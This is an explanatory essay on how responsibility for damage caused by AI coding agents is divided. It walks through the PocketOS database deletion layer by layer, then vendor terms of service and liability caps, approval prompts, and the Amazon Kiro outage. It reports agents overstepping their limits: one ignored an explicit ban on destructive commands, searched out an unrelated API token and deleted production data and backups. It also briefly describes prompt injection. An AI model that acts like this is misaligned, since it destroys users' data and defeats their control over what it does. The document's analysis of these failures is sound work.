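# How blame for damage done by AI agents is shifted onto users' prompts and settings

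## The parts of an AI agent and who controls each

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools that let it do things like run commands or send messages. People use agents to write software and manage servers, for example, and some agents have deleted files, wiped databases or changed systems that nobody had asked them to touch. Afterwards, people often blame the user for giving vague instructions, granting too much access or not keeping proper backups. This claim of user error, that the user's mistake and not the product caused the damage, is sometimes true.

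Whether the user's prompt or settings are to blame in a given case depends on who could have changed which parts of the agent. Several companies usually supply these parts, and the user controls only some of them, even though the agent looks like a single product to its user. A deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small American software company, involved all of these parts, and both PocketOS and its hosting company have publicly described what happened.

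### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. In a long post on X dated 25 April, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane described what had happened the day before.

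The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes before release, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. It found an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program's requests, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a short deletion request. This deleted the live production database and the backups attached to the volume. According to Crane, all this took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

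### The layers, from the model to the backups

The model is the central part of an agent. It takes in text, including the user's request, the contents of files and the output of earlier commands, and produces text, which can include instructions to use a tool. Its model behaviour, meaning what it tends to produce under a given prompt and set-up, comes from training that only the company that trained it can change. A user can choose a different model. Crane expected vendors to reply that he should have used a better one, and wrote that he was already running the best the industry sold. This was slightly out of date, because his model, Opus 4.6, had been Anthropic's flagship only until the middle of that month, as Chandler (2026) noted in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

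A model alone cannot delete anything. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, passes it instructions and carries out its commands. The programmer Simon Willison, in *111 posts tagged "ai-agents"*, describes agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and the harness runs that loop. It sends text to the model, receives a command, executes it, returns the result and repeats. It can therefore inspect each command before executing it, and can block it or ask the user to approve it. Anysphere writes Cursor's harness, and customers can adjust it only where Anysphere has provided a setting. Crane quoted a promise in Cursor's documentation that "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that could damage production systems. The command in this case was hard to catch by name because the agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, and the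 deletion appeared only in the content of the request.

Harnesses come with default settings, such as whether the agent must ask before it runs a command. The vendor picks the defaults and the user may change them, so responsibility for a setting depends on whether the user changed it. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) lists the lack of a manual approval step among the failures at PocketOS, and suggests that whoever installed Cursor there may have relied on it too heavily. That may be so, but Crane did not specify in his post whether he had switched approvals off, left a default unchanged, or expected the advertised guardrail to prevent the damage. These would be different mistakes, and only the first would be plain user error.

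The next layer is what the user writes, which includes the prompt for the task and any rule files, standing instructions that the harness shows to the model each time. The vendor adds its own instructions, called a system prompt. PocketOS had rules of both kinds, and Crane later opened his rules file on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. It told the agent never to guess and banned destructive commands that the user had not requested. The rule that the agent reproduced afterwards was narrower. It forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands", and git is the program that tracks versions of code, so a very literal reader could conclude that the rule did not apply to a request to Railway. The broader ban in Crane's file did cover such a request, and the agent deleted the volume anyway. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

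An agent's permissions and credentials determine what it can do, regardless of its instructions. Least privilege, a computer security rule much older than AI agents, means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* compares this to a hotel key, which opens only one room, so a stolen key can harm only one guest. The token at PocketOS was closer to a master key. Crane had made it to add and remove custom web domains, but it could also delete volumes. He wrote that he would never have stored it had he known this.

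Control over this layer is split between the customer, who decides which tokens to create and where to keep them, and the hosting company, which decides which kinds exist and how clearly to explain them. Crane claimed that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root", or all-powerful. That was partly wrong. Railway's *Public API* lists account, workspace and project tokens, and according to Railway's current advice, a project token reaches one environment within one project. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab wrote that the token had account scope, the widest available, and that a narrower type had existed but "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A weaker version of Crane's complaint is still valid, because the three types differ in how much of an account they reach,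 and Railway lists no type limited to managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live product, a project token for managing them would have had to reach production too.

As O'Reilly points out, a narrower token for the agent's task would not have been enough, because the agent went looking for another token and found one. Tokens that expire quickly would have helped, because they no longer work if something finds them later. A sandbox would also have helped, because it would have hidden the file by letting the agent see only part of the file system. But a sandbox makes an agent less useful, which is one reason people don't use one.

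The user has no control over how outside services work. Railway customers who deleted a volume through the website dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a volumeDelete request sent to the API, the interface for other software, deleted the volume immediately and irreversibly. Abdelwahab called the API route a legacy endpoint, an older entry point that the company had not updated to match the rest. Crane wanted it to require a confirmation that no agent could complete by itself. O'Reilly disagrees, arguing that APIs exist for automation and that anyone who wants a human check has to build one. Railway's eventual fix avoided this dispute by making API deletions wait 48 hours too, so automated scripts run as before and a mistaken call can be undone.

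The last part is the backups. Customers choose whether and how often Railway copies their data, and Railway chooses where the copies are stored. Railway's public documentation included the sentence that Crane quoted with some bitterness, and still lists it among the caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Before the PocketOS deletion, tlonny had asked on the company's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, whether there was any way to keep backups when someone wiped a volume. Customers can also lose a volume without an agent being involved. Two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, another customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had replaced a production volume by accident, and did not mention AI. Railway now advises customers that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the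 volume, for which they need a separate export of the database.

### The recovery

Published accounts of how much data PocketOS recovered contradict one another, mostly because they describe different days. On Saturday 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway could not say whether recovery was possible and that he had restored a three-month-old backup. His customers were working again, but without any data from those three months. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported the loss at that stage and called it irretrievable.

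Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery of the data on the Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his message with a date of Monday 27 April, probably because of a time zone difference. Tom's Hardware described the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again. Chandler, writing on 4 May, described PocketOS as still recovering from the three-month-old copy, but that copy was a stopgap used on the first weekend.

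The reported recovery times also measure different things. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration came within 30 minutes of the two men making direct contact. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) puts it at about an hour. The whole disruption lasted from Friday afternoon to Sunday. The much-repeated figure of 30 hours is roughly how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the ticket.

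The data survived because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. PocketOS could not see or restore these. Abdelwahab also wrote that the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, so it is unclear whether they had really been deleted. SecureWorld reports that the data was recovered from the disaster backups. PocketOS was lucky to be hosted by Railway, because according to O'Reilly the largest cloud companies keep no such copies to rescue customers who delete their own data.

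### What each party said

Crane asked readers to see the event as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He left Anthropic's share of the responsibility for a later post. He wrote little about his own part except that he had not known what the token could do. A few days later, he told Leib, "I thought we were protected."

In his statement to ABC News, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that held a fully permissioned token and called an old endpoint. The phrase treats the agent as the customer's, though PocketOS had built neither the model nor the harness. Abdelwahab's longer account was more generous to the customer. He conceded the missing delay and the confusing token page, and wrote that agents were stretching the assumptions behind the API. Railway itself markets its service for use with coding agents, including Cursor. Tom's Hardware found no statement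 from Cursor or Anthropic in the days after the deletion, and Anthropic had not yet replied to Live Science when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

According to a commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, PocketOS's website attributed the outage to an "infrastructure incident" at a service provider. If the commenter copied the notice correctly, the explanation PocketOS gave its customers, the rental firms, did not mention the agent.

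### Several causes at once

Something is a but-for cause of damage if the damage would not have happened had that one thing been absent or different and everything else stayed the same. At PocketOS, nearly every layer contained a but-for cause.

| Layer | A change that would have helped | Who could have made it | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stopping to ask when the credential did not match | Anthropic | The deletion |
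| Harness | Blocking deletion requests to live services | Anysphere | The deletion |
| Default settings | Approval before every command, if the user then refused | Anysphere for all users, PocketOS for itself | The deletion |
| Prompt and rule files | An explicit ban on deleting Railway volumes | PocketOS | Uncertain, since the agent broke a broader ban |
| Credentials | Keeping the token where the agent could not read it | PocketOS | The deletion |
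| Outside service | A 48-hour delay on API deletions | Railway | Most of the outage |
| Backups | A recent copy elsewhere that the customer could restore | PocketOS or Railway | Most of the outage |

The answer depends on which harm is being considered. Separate backups would not have stopped the agent from deleting the database, but they would have cut the disruption from a weekend to about an hour. The support engineer's misunderstanding played no part in the deletion but did much to prolong the disruption. The rule file is the only unclear case. PocketOS had already told the agent not to do this kind of thing, and nobody can tell from one event whether more exact wording would have worked.

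The test also admits too many causes. Crane's founding of PocketOS qualifies, since without it there would have been no database to delete, but nobody cites it as the cause. Anyone who names a single cause has therefore chosen one of many, for reasons the test does not supply. Accounts of this case differ. In the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision"; the entry's summary is itself AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* carries a machine-made classification with "AI" as the main cause, and lists PocketOS as both the system's deployer and one of the parties harmed. *Help! Nobody (Cursor Running Opus Agent) Just Burned PocketOS to the Ground*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, classifies the incident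 under two standard categories of agent risk, misuse of tools and abuse of privileges.

Others did not blame the model at all. ServiceNow wrote that the model "didn't fail" and blamed the architecture around it, and SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) likewise says that the agent did what its makers built it to do. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits from this diagnosis. Better barriers would have contained the agent, but that does not mean it behaved properly. A model that deletes a database against its instructions has failed at something, even if other things failed too. O'Reilly is more accurate in calling AI an amplifier of existing weaknesses, since a person making the same mistakes would have made them slowly, with time to notice.

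### Four questions in one

People who ask "Whose fault was it?" are usually asking four questions at once: what caused the damage, who deserves blame for it, who must pay, and who could most cheaply prevent the next case. The answer may not be the same party for all four.

Four organisations contributed to the damage at PocketOS, but how much each is to blame depends on what its people knew and what they could control. Crane left a powerful token in a readable file and relied on backups whose main limitation Railway had published. Both were real lapses, as commenters on Hacker News and elsewhere told him. Railway had put a delay on its dashboard but not on its API, and it had designed the page where customers chose their tokens. Anysphere also had some warning. Crane cited a Cursor team member who, in December 2025, acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to limit the agent to read-only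 work, after an agent had kept running commands despite an order to stop.

People tend to blame whoever was closest to an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this habit in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can end up protecting the technology, by absorbing the blame and legal responsibility when the system as a whole malfunctions. Two of her main cases were the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, leaving a confusing situation to pilots who, after years of automation, had little practice flying by hand at altitude. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. In Elish's view,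 control had moved from people to machines over decades while ideas about who is responsible had hardly changed, though she did not claim that the operators had done everything right. She thought blame could fall on operators without anyone intending it, because of how the system is structured and how the press reports accidents.

Crane partly fits the description. He controlled nothing during the nine seconds, and by his account he had not asked for any deletion. But he had earlier decided where to keep the token and whether to keep a copy of his data with a second company, while a pilot on flight 447 had no comparable say in the design of the aircraft. Crane also had an unusual means of defending himself, a post that by Leib's count had drawn more than 6.8 million views within days. Blame can also be shifted away from users, as when a company whose own settings were careless tells its customers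 that the AI or the hosting provider was at fault, and so escapes criticism it deserves.

Contracts and courts determine who must pay for the damage, and that can be someone who did nothing wrong. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Meanwhile, a large part of the burden fell on the rental firms, which spent a Saturday doing manual work even though they did not control any layer.

The fourth question concerns future accidents, and economists of accident law have given it much attention. Railway's repair is the obvious candidate for preventing them. The company changed one endpoint within days, and the change protects all its customers from any caller, whether an agent, a faulty script or a tired employee. Asking each customer to find and replace every token with excessive permissions would cost far more and work less reliably. But the repair protects only Railway's customers. If an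 agent meets the same obstacle while working with another host that doesn't delay deletions, the only safeguards will be its training, the harness and any restrictions its user remembered to set.

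## Terms of service, warnings and approval requests

Companies that supply AI agents decide in advance how much responsibility to accept for them. They state this in contracts and product documentation, and add to it each time their software asks a user to approve an action. PocketOS had therefore accepted terms on liability before it lost any data, and most such terms apply whatever an investigation later finds caused the loss.

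Suppose an agent deletes a small firm's database and the firm has no backup. The firm spends $30,000 rebuilding its records, loses $20,000 in sales in the meantime, and asks the vendor for the full $50,000.

### Which contract applies

Vendors write different terms for consumers and businesses. The plan usually determines which terms apply, so two people doing the same job with the same agent can have different rights. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to its coding agent, Claude Code, on Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms on Team and Enterprise plans and through the API. A freelance programmer who repairs a client's database on a Pro plan has a consumer contract, although the work is commercial.

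OpenAI similarly has separate terms for businesses and individuals. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI's business agreement covers its APIs, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business, among other products, while the consumer terms generally apply to individuals. Anyone who uses Cursor accepts Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, unless they work for a company that has signed a separate master agreement.

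Some users have no contract with the company that trained the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to build products for their own users, and Cursor is one such product. If PocketOS used Claude through its Cursor subscription and had no Anthropic account of its own, Anthropic's contract was with Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. PocketOS could not then have relied on any promise in that contract, and a claim against Anthropic would have depended mainly on general liability law.

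### Responsibility for the agent's actions

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, contain the most direct clause on agents, which ConductAtlas lists as a new addition. The clause covers "dots and related agentic features". The user decides what "access, authority, and instructions" to give them and is responsible for the actions they take on the user's behalf. The user must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including giving clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing what the agent does.

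These duties match the accusations users face after an accident: that the prompt was vague, the access was too wide and nobody was watching. The section does not give OpenAI a matching duty, such as keeping an agent within the limits a user has set. If the firm in the example had set a clear limit and the agent had ignored it, the firm would still be responsible for the deletion, even though it had done part of what the clause requires.

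Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since 8 October 2025, are just as broad. They define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, based on the user's inputs, and give software manipulation and system interactions as examples. The user is responsible for "all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". On a plain reading, this includes a deletion that the user never requested. A customer could reply that an act their instructions had forbidden was not "based on" those instructions. But the agent was still working on the user's task, and the definition does not settle which reading is right. Two sentences later the wording is narrower, and the user promises that "directing Claude to take Actions" will not break the law. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue from the contrast that "all Actions" includes those nobody directed.

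Anysphere's terms tie responsibility to a setting. A clause headed "Auto-Code Execution" covers any feature that runs code without manual review. A user who enables such a feature assumes all the risks, including data loss and system outages, and becomes solely responsible for "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring". Under this clause, the firm would bear the full $50,000 if it had switched the feature on. If the firm had left approvals in place, Anysphere would have to rely on a more general clause, under which users bear the risks of using any "Suggestions", its word for the code and other output that Cursor produces. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, traced that allocation of risk to a June 2025 update, which also added a list of the ways AI models can fail.

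Companies whose services agents use have begun to write similar clauses. ConductAtlas quotes one from Instacart, a grocery delivery company, under which customers connect outside automated tools at their own risk, because such tools may "act inconsistently with your intent". If an agent orders the wrong groceries, both its vendor and Instacart may therefore have terms that make the customer responsible.

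The word "agent" may mislead people. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person and owes that person duties such as loyalty and care. An estate agent who sells a client's house against instructions breaks such a duty. AI vendors use the word without taking on these duties. Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI companies to accept the duties voluntarily, compared the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in April 2026. It found that all four shifted risk to the user without accepting any duty of loyalty, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. OpenAI's business agreement goes further, stating that OpenAI and its customer are not "legal partners or agents".

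### The duty to check results

Vendors also require users to check what the system produces. OpenAI's consumer *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, require users to evaluate output, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy".

This duty makes sense for text. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract can compare it with the original before sending it to a client. It makes less sense for actions, because a harness that does not stop for approval carries out the model's command immediately. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and afterwards a person could only confirm that it was gone. Users can usefully check an irreversible action only if the harness shows it to them beforehand in a form they can understand.

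Anthropic's terms for businesses are more workable. Anthropic asks commercial customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". A company can do much of this before an agent starts, for instance by deciding that no agent may work on live systems unsupervised. The commercial terms also cover only inputs and outputs, with no category of "Actions", so a business customer does not expressly accept responsibility for everything the agent does. However, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, which would probably include an agent's commands.

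In the example, the firm's duty to check mainly gives the vendor a defense, which is that the firm agreed to review the agent's work and did not. That may be a fair criticism if the firm left the agent alone with its only copy of the data, but it is weaker if the agent reached a system the firm did not know it could access.

### "As is"

A customer can usually claim money under a contract only if the vendor broke a promise. In many places the law implies some promises that the contract doesn't state, such as that a product is of ordinary quality, which American lawyers call merchantability, or that it suits a purpose the seller knew about. Selling something "as is" removes these implied promises as far as the law permits.

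All the vendors compared here limit their promises or their liability. Anysphere does not promise that its service will be free of errors or that it will correct them. OpenAI gives consumers no warranty that their content will be "secure or not lost or altered". Replit, whose agent builds and hosts apps, accepts no liability for property damage resulting from use of its service, according to terms dated 3 August 2026 and quoted by ConductAtlas. So a firm whose database an agent deleted cannot argue that the vendor implicitly promised an agent competent enough not to delete it.

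Business agreements sometimes restore one warranty. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, replaced in January 2026, OpenAI warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". Crane complained that Cursor's documentation had advertised guardrails against destructive commands. After an agent causes damage, a customer with a warranty like OpenAI's could argue that such a safeguard did not work as the vendor described. That argument would be harder to make under Anysphere's general terms, which disclaim both express and implied warranties.

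European consumers keep more legal protection than American ones. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland contain the same clause on "all Actions", but they preserve the customer's legal right to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. They disclaim only unforeseeable loss, whereas the American version disclaims even foreseeable damages. A European customer could point out that Anthropic warns that actions may not "operate as you intended", which suggests it foresaw mistakes of this kind. But these terms apply only to people acting mainly outside their trade or profession, so the small firm in the example could not rely on them.

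### How much of the $50,000 is left

A customer who proves a broken promise still faces two further limits on what they can recover. An exclusion removes certain kinds of loss, and a cap limits the total for the rest. Exclusions often depend on whether a loss is direct or indirect. Direct loss follows naturally from the failure itself, as the $30,000 spent on rebuilding records plausibly does. The $20,000 in lost sales looks more like indirect loss, which nearly all these contracts exclude.

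Whether the firm could recover the $30,000 depends on the contract. Anthropic's American consumer terms exclude direct damages too, so as written they would leave the firm with nothing. The cap would matter only if a court refused to apply that exclusion. OpenAI lists loss of data among the damages it excludes for consumers, and Anthropic does the same for businesses. Anysphere does not mention data in its exclusion, and neither did OpenAI in its business agreement of May 2025. Under those two contracts, the firm could at least argue that rebuilding the records was a direct cost.

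The terms also cap how much the firm could recover. The table shows the maximum at two levels of spending, assuming the firm had paid the same fee every month for a year and no exclusion applied. The Google figures come from the comparison by Loyal Agents. The dates for Anysphere's terms and Anthropic's commercial terms come from separate ConductAtlas summaries.

| Terms | Version | Cap | Most at $20 a month | Most at $500 a month |
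|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | $3,000 |
| Anysphere, general | 13 January 2026 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | $3,000 |
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | $6,000 |
| Google, general | 22 May 2024 | Twelve months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 | $6,000 |
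| Anthropic, commercial | 17 June 2025 | Twelve months' fees | $240 | $6,000 |
| OpenAI, business | May 2025, with the same cap in January 2026 | Twelve months' fees | $240 | $6,000 |

To recover the full $50,000 under a twelve-month cap, the firm would need to have been spending about $4,170 a month, or about twice that under a six-month cap. The caps are based on what the customer paid, which has little to do with how much damage an agent can do. An agent on a $20 subscription can delete a company's main database if it finds a token that allows it.

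OpenAI's business agreement has an exception to its liability cap for wilful misconduct and gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. ConductAtlas confirms that the 2026 version keeps this exception. A customer might rely on it if the vendor had known for months that a safeguard was broken and kept advertising it. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such exception and exempt only indemnities from the limits.

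Customers get even less protection when they use experimental features. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, business customers who use a beta service can recover at most $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepted no liability for betas in its 2025 business agreement. Anysphere accepts none under its *Master Services Agreement*, which describes betas as for evaluation and "not for production use". That warning is reasonable for a customer who knows which features are in beta, but it helps less if an agent that the customer started in a test environment reaches production on its own, as the one at PocketOS did.

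Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $240. OpenAI also requires consumers to settle disputes individually through arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account or use a small claims court. This makes it hard to combine many small claims into one large case, although OpenAI's terms let the arbitration company handle similar claims in batches once 25 or more customers with the same or similar lawyers file them. Courts may not enforce all these limits, and most of the contracts include a statement that local law may override some of them.

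### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually when an outsider sues them. It matters when the data belonged to a third party, as at PocketOS, where the rental firms suffered much of the harm. In the earlier example, the firm's clients might have lost the $50,000 and sued the vendor for it.

Under its American consumer terms, Anthropic could ask the user to cover losses related to their use of the service or its actions, including reasonable legal fees. No clause caps this indemnity, and the terms cap only what Anthropic owes the user. Someone who could recover $120 from Anthropic for their own loss might therefore owe Anthropic $50,000 for a client's loss.

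Business customers have a narrower obligation to indemnify. Anthropic asks them to cover claims about the data they provide or about use that breaks certain rules, and an accidental deletion may involve neither. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations. Anysphere asks for one in several situations, including "misuse" of the service, which the clause does not define. Letting Cursor run commands automatically is hard to call misuse, because Anysphere built and labelled that feature. A customer who gives the agent a token with unrestricted permissions might be accused of it.

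Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against claims of infringing intellectual property, such as copyright, but neither extends this indemnity to deleted data. OpenAI also withdraws its indemnity for outputs if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant safety feature. OpenAI can therefore use the customer's configuration as a defence even in the one area where it has agreed to pay. The clause also treats a customer who never found a setting the same as one who deliberately switched it off.

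### Dividing the work in product documentation

Product documentation is less formal than a contract but often more informative about who is responsible for what. Replit publishes a table that divides dozens of tasks between itself and its customers, partly modelled on one Microsoft uses for AI services. Replit is responsible for the harness and for generating code, while the customer is responsible for writing prompts, reviewing the code and approving sensitive actions the agent proposes, such as publishing an app or changing a stored password.

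Most of these divisions are sensible, since Replit cannot know what a customer's app is supposed to do and a customer cannot repair Replit's harness. Replit also backs up the code of published apps and the contents of databases it manages, a job other companies leave to customers. If the $50,000 of data was in a database Replit manages, the firm would have a good chance of recovering it without a legal claim. It would have to rely on its own backups if the agent had reached a database hosted elsewhere.

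However, the table assigns the customer approval of actions that the agent *proposes*, and has no row for actions that the agent takes without proposing them. Replit might treat a deletion that nobody requested or foresaw as a failure of the harness, which is Replit's responsibility, or as an incident originating in the customer's project, which is the customer's. The customer's prompt and the agent's behaviour both contribute to such an incident, and dividing responsibility by task does not separate them.

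Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document hoping that an agent will obey them, shows the same difficulty. Replit adds protections to its harness but does not guarantee that they will work, and it asks customers to avoid giving the agent untrusted material that they have not cleaned first. Customers can clean a file before they upload it, but they can hardly clean a page that the agent finds during a search, because they have not seen it.

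Other warnings ask users to investigate the companies that an agent connects to. OpenAI tells users, in capital letters, not to enable an app in ChatGPT unless they know and trust the underlying application and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. Users whose agents buy things must monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider. Monitoring a bank account is ordinary prudence, but very few people read two legal documents for every app, and OpenAI presumably knows this. Such a warning does little to change behaviour, but it gives the company a record of having warned users.

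### What an approval request records

An approval request warns the user about one particular action, which the harness holds back until the user allows it. The model chose the action, but once the user has answered, the record contains a person's decision. After a deletion, for example, anyone who reads the record will see that the agent proposed it and the user approved it.

The record of a user's approval may be accurate but omit how long the user looked at the request, whether they could have understood it and how many others they had answered that morning. If Cursor had asked Crane to approve the deletion at PocketOS, it might have shown him a long line of code containing the name of a Railway operation and an identification number. He might well have noticed the word "delete". But he did not know that the token could delete volumes, and he might have assumed that the command concerned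 the test environment, as his task did. His approval would have looked like informed consent even if he had misunderstood the request.

A useful approval request would state the consequence in plain language, such as "This command will permanently delete the live database and its backups." The harness often cannot determine the consequence because it depends on an outside company's rules. For example, Railway's dashboard and API treated the same deletion differently at the time.

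Frequent requests also make careful review less likely. People respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, which psychologists call habituation, so a user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may approve the next one with little attention. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the user will meet a dangerous one about every 50 working days. Reading each request for ten seconds would take more than half an hour a day, or about 28 hours for each dangerous command. If that command would have destroyed $50,000 of data, the reading is worth the time, provided that the user is still paying attention when the command arrives. But on every day before that, a user who skips the reading loses nothing and finishes work sooner. Replit asks customers to treat approval as "a real review, not a click-through". This is good advice, but every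 unnecessary request makes it harder to follow.

If nearly all of an agent's proposals are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. The better measure is how often users approve commands they would have refused had they understood them. Ordinary approval logs don't record this. Measuring it would require inserting harmful-looking requests on purpose or asking users afterwards what they thought they had allowed.

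Users who tire of approval requests can switch to an automatic mode, if the harness offers one, but the vendor can still blame them for the damage. It can say that they chose to turn approvals off, whereas before it could say that they allowed the command. Under Anysphere's clause on automatic execution, that choice includes accepting the risk of data loss. A user can avoid both arguments only by keeping approvals on, recognising the dangerous command and refusing it.

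Both answers are sometimes fair. A programmer who reads a clear request to delete the live database and approves it anyway has made a mistake, and so has one who turns off approvals on a machine that holds the only copy of a client's records. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits a different user, who was asked for approval but had no realistic way to judge what the action would do, although the log will usually look the same for all three.

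### Security reports

The user's permission can also affect whether a vendor treats a problem as a flaw in its product. Security teams generally look for ways to cross a boundary the product is supposed to enforce, such as by reading another customer's files. A researcher might show that a malicious document can make an agent delete a user's files. Because the user told the agent to read the document, the vendor may reply that the agent used only the access the user had granted and that no boundary failed. Vendors sometimes decline reports for this reason.

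The vendor's reply has some merit. The ability to delete files on request is not in itself a defect, and a security team that accepted every such report would never finish. But a user who gives an agent access to a folder for a task rarely means to let anyone who writes a document the agent reads empty that folder. The vendor treats this permission as covering anything technically possible. If the vendor then closes the report, it may have no deadline for a repair, and other customers may not be told about the danger.

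According to Replit's documentation, the company triages and fixes flaws in its platform, and customers triage flaws in the apps they have built. A report that an agent obeyed a hostile document may not clearly belong to either, because it involves both Replit's harness and a document the customer supplied.

### The vendors' case

Vendors have a serious argument that customers should bear much of this risk, because customers know things the vendor does not. A vendor cannot easily tell whether a token controls a hobby website or a hospital's appointment system, or whether a copy of the data exists elsewhere. The customer can find out, and also decides what the agent may access. Replit relies on this reasoning when it leaves some tasks entirely to customers because they "depend on context only you have".

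Another argument for limiting liability is price. Two customers may each pay $20 a month, one with $500 of data at risk and the other with $5 million. If the vendor promised to replace whatever an agent destroyed, it would have to raise the price for both or inspect each customer's systems, as an insurer might. Anthropic and Anysphere both state in their terms that they would not offer the service without the limits on liability. That is partly a negotiating position, but a vendor could not easily cover unlimited data losses with $20 subscriptions.

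The argument is strongest for backups and the value of the data. It is weaker for model behaviour, which AI companies and vendors are better placed to understand than the customer is. The company that trained a model can test how often it deletes things nobody asked it to delete, and a vendor that runs agents for many customers can look for patterns in the failures they report. A single customer may see only one such failure in years, and may see none before an expensive one. Crane could have known that his backups were in the wrong place, because Railway had published that fact, but he had no comparable way to learn how likely his agent was to look for another token when its own did not work.

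A contract that followed this reasoning would make the customer responsible for protecting valuable data, and the vendor responsible when an agent broke a clear instruction or got past an advertised safeguard. Clauses covering "all Actions" make the customer responsible for much more. Not every company in the chain has to use them, and Loyal Agents points out that a company selling an agent can accept limited duties to its own customers even if the company supplying the model accepts none. For instance, Anysphere could agree to pay up to a fixed sum when Cursor runs a destructive command that its guardrails were supposed to stop.

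## How companies name a cause after an incident

Contracts divide responsibility before an agent does any damage, but afterwards the company has to tell customers, staff and journalists what went wrong. It usually names one cause, although such damage tends to have several, so its account can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. The cause it names also affects whether people expect users to take more care or the agent's maker to fix the agent.

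Amazon and the Financial Times argued publicly over whether an AI agent or its user was to blame for a December 2025 outage. The case is unusual because the user Amazon blamed was its own engineer.

### The Cost Explorer outage

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, what they are spending. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in mainland China for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the cause on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources the service ran on. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who told the newspaper that engineers had "let the AI resolve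 an issue without intervention".

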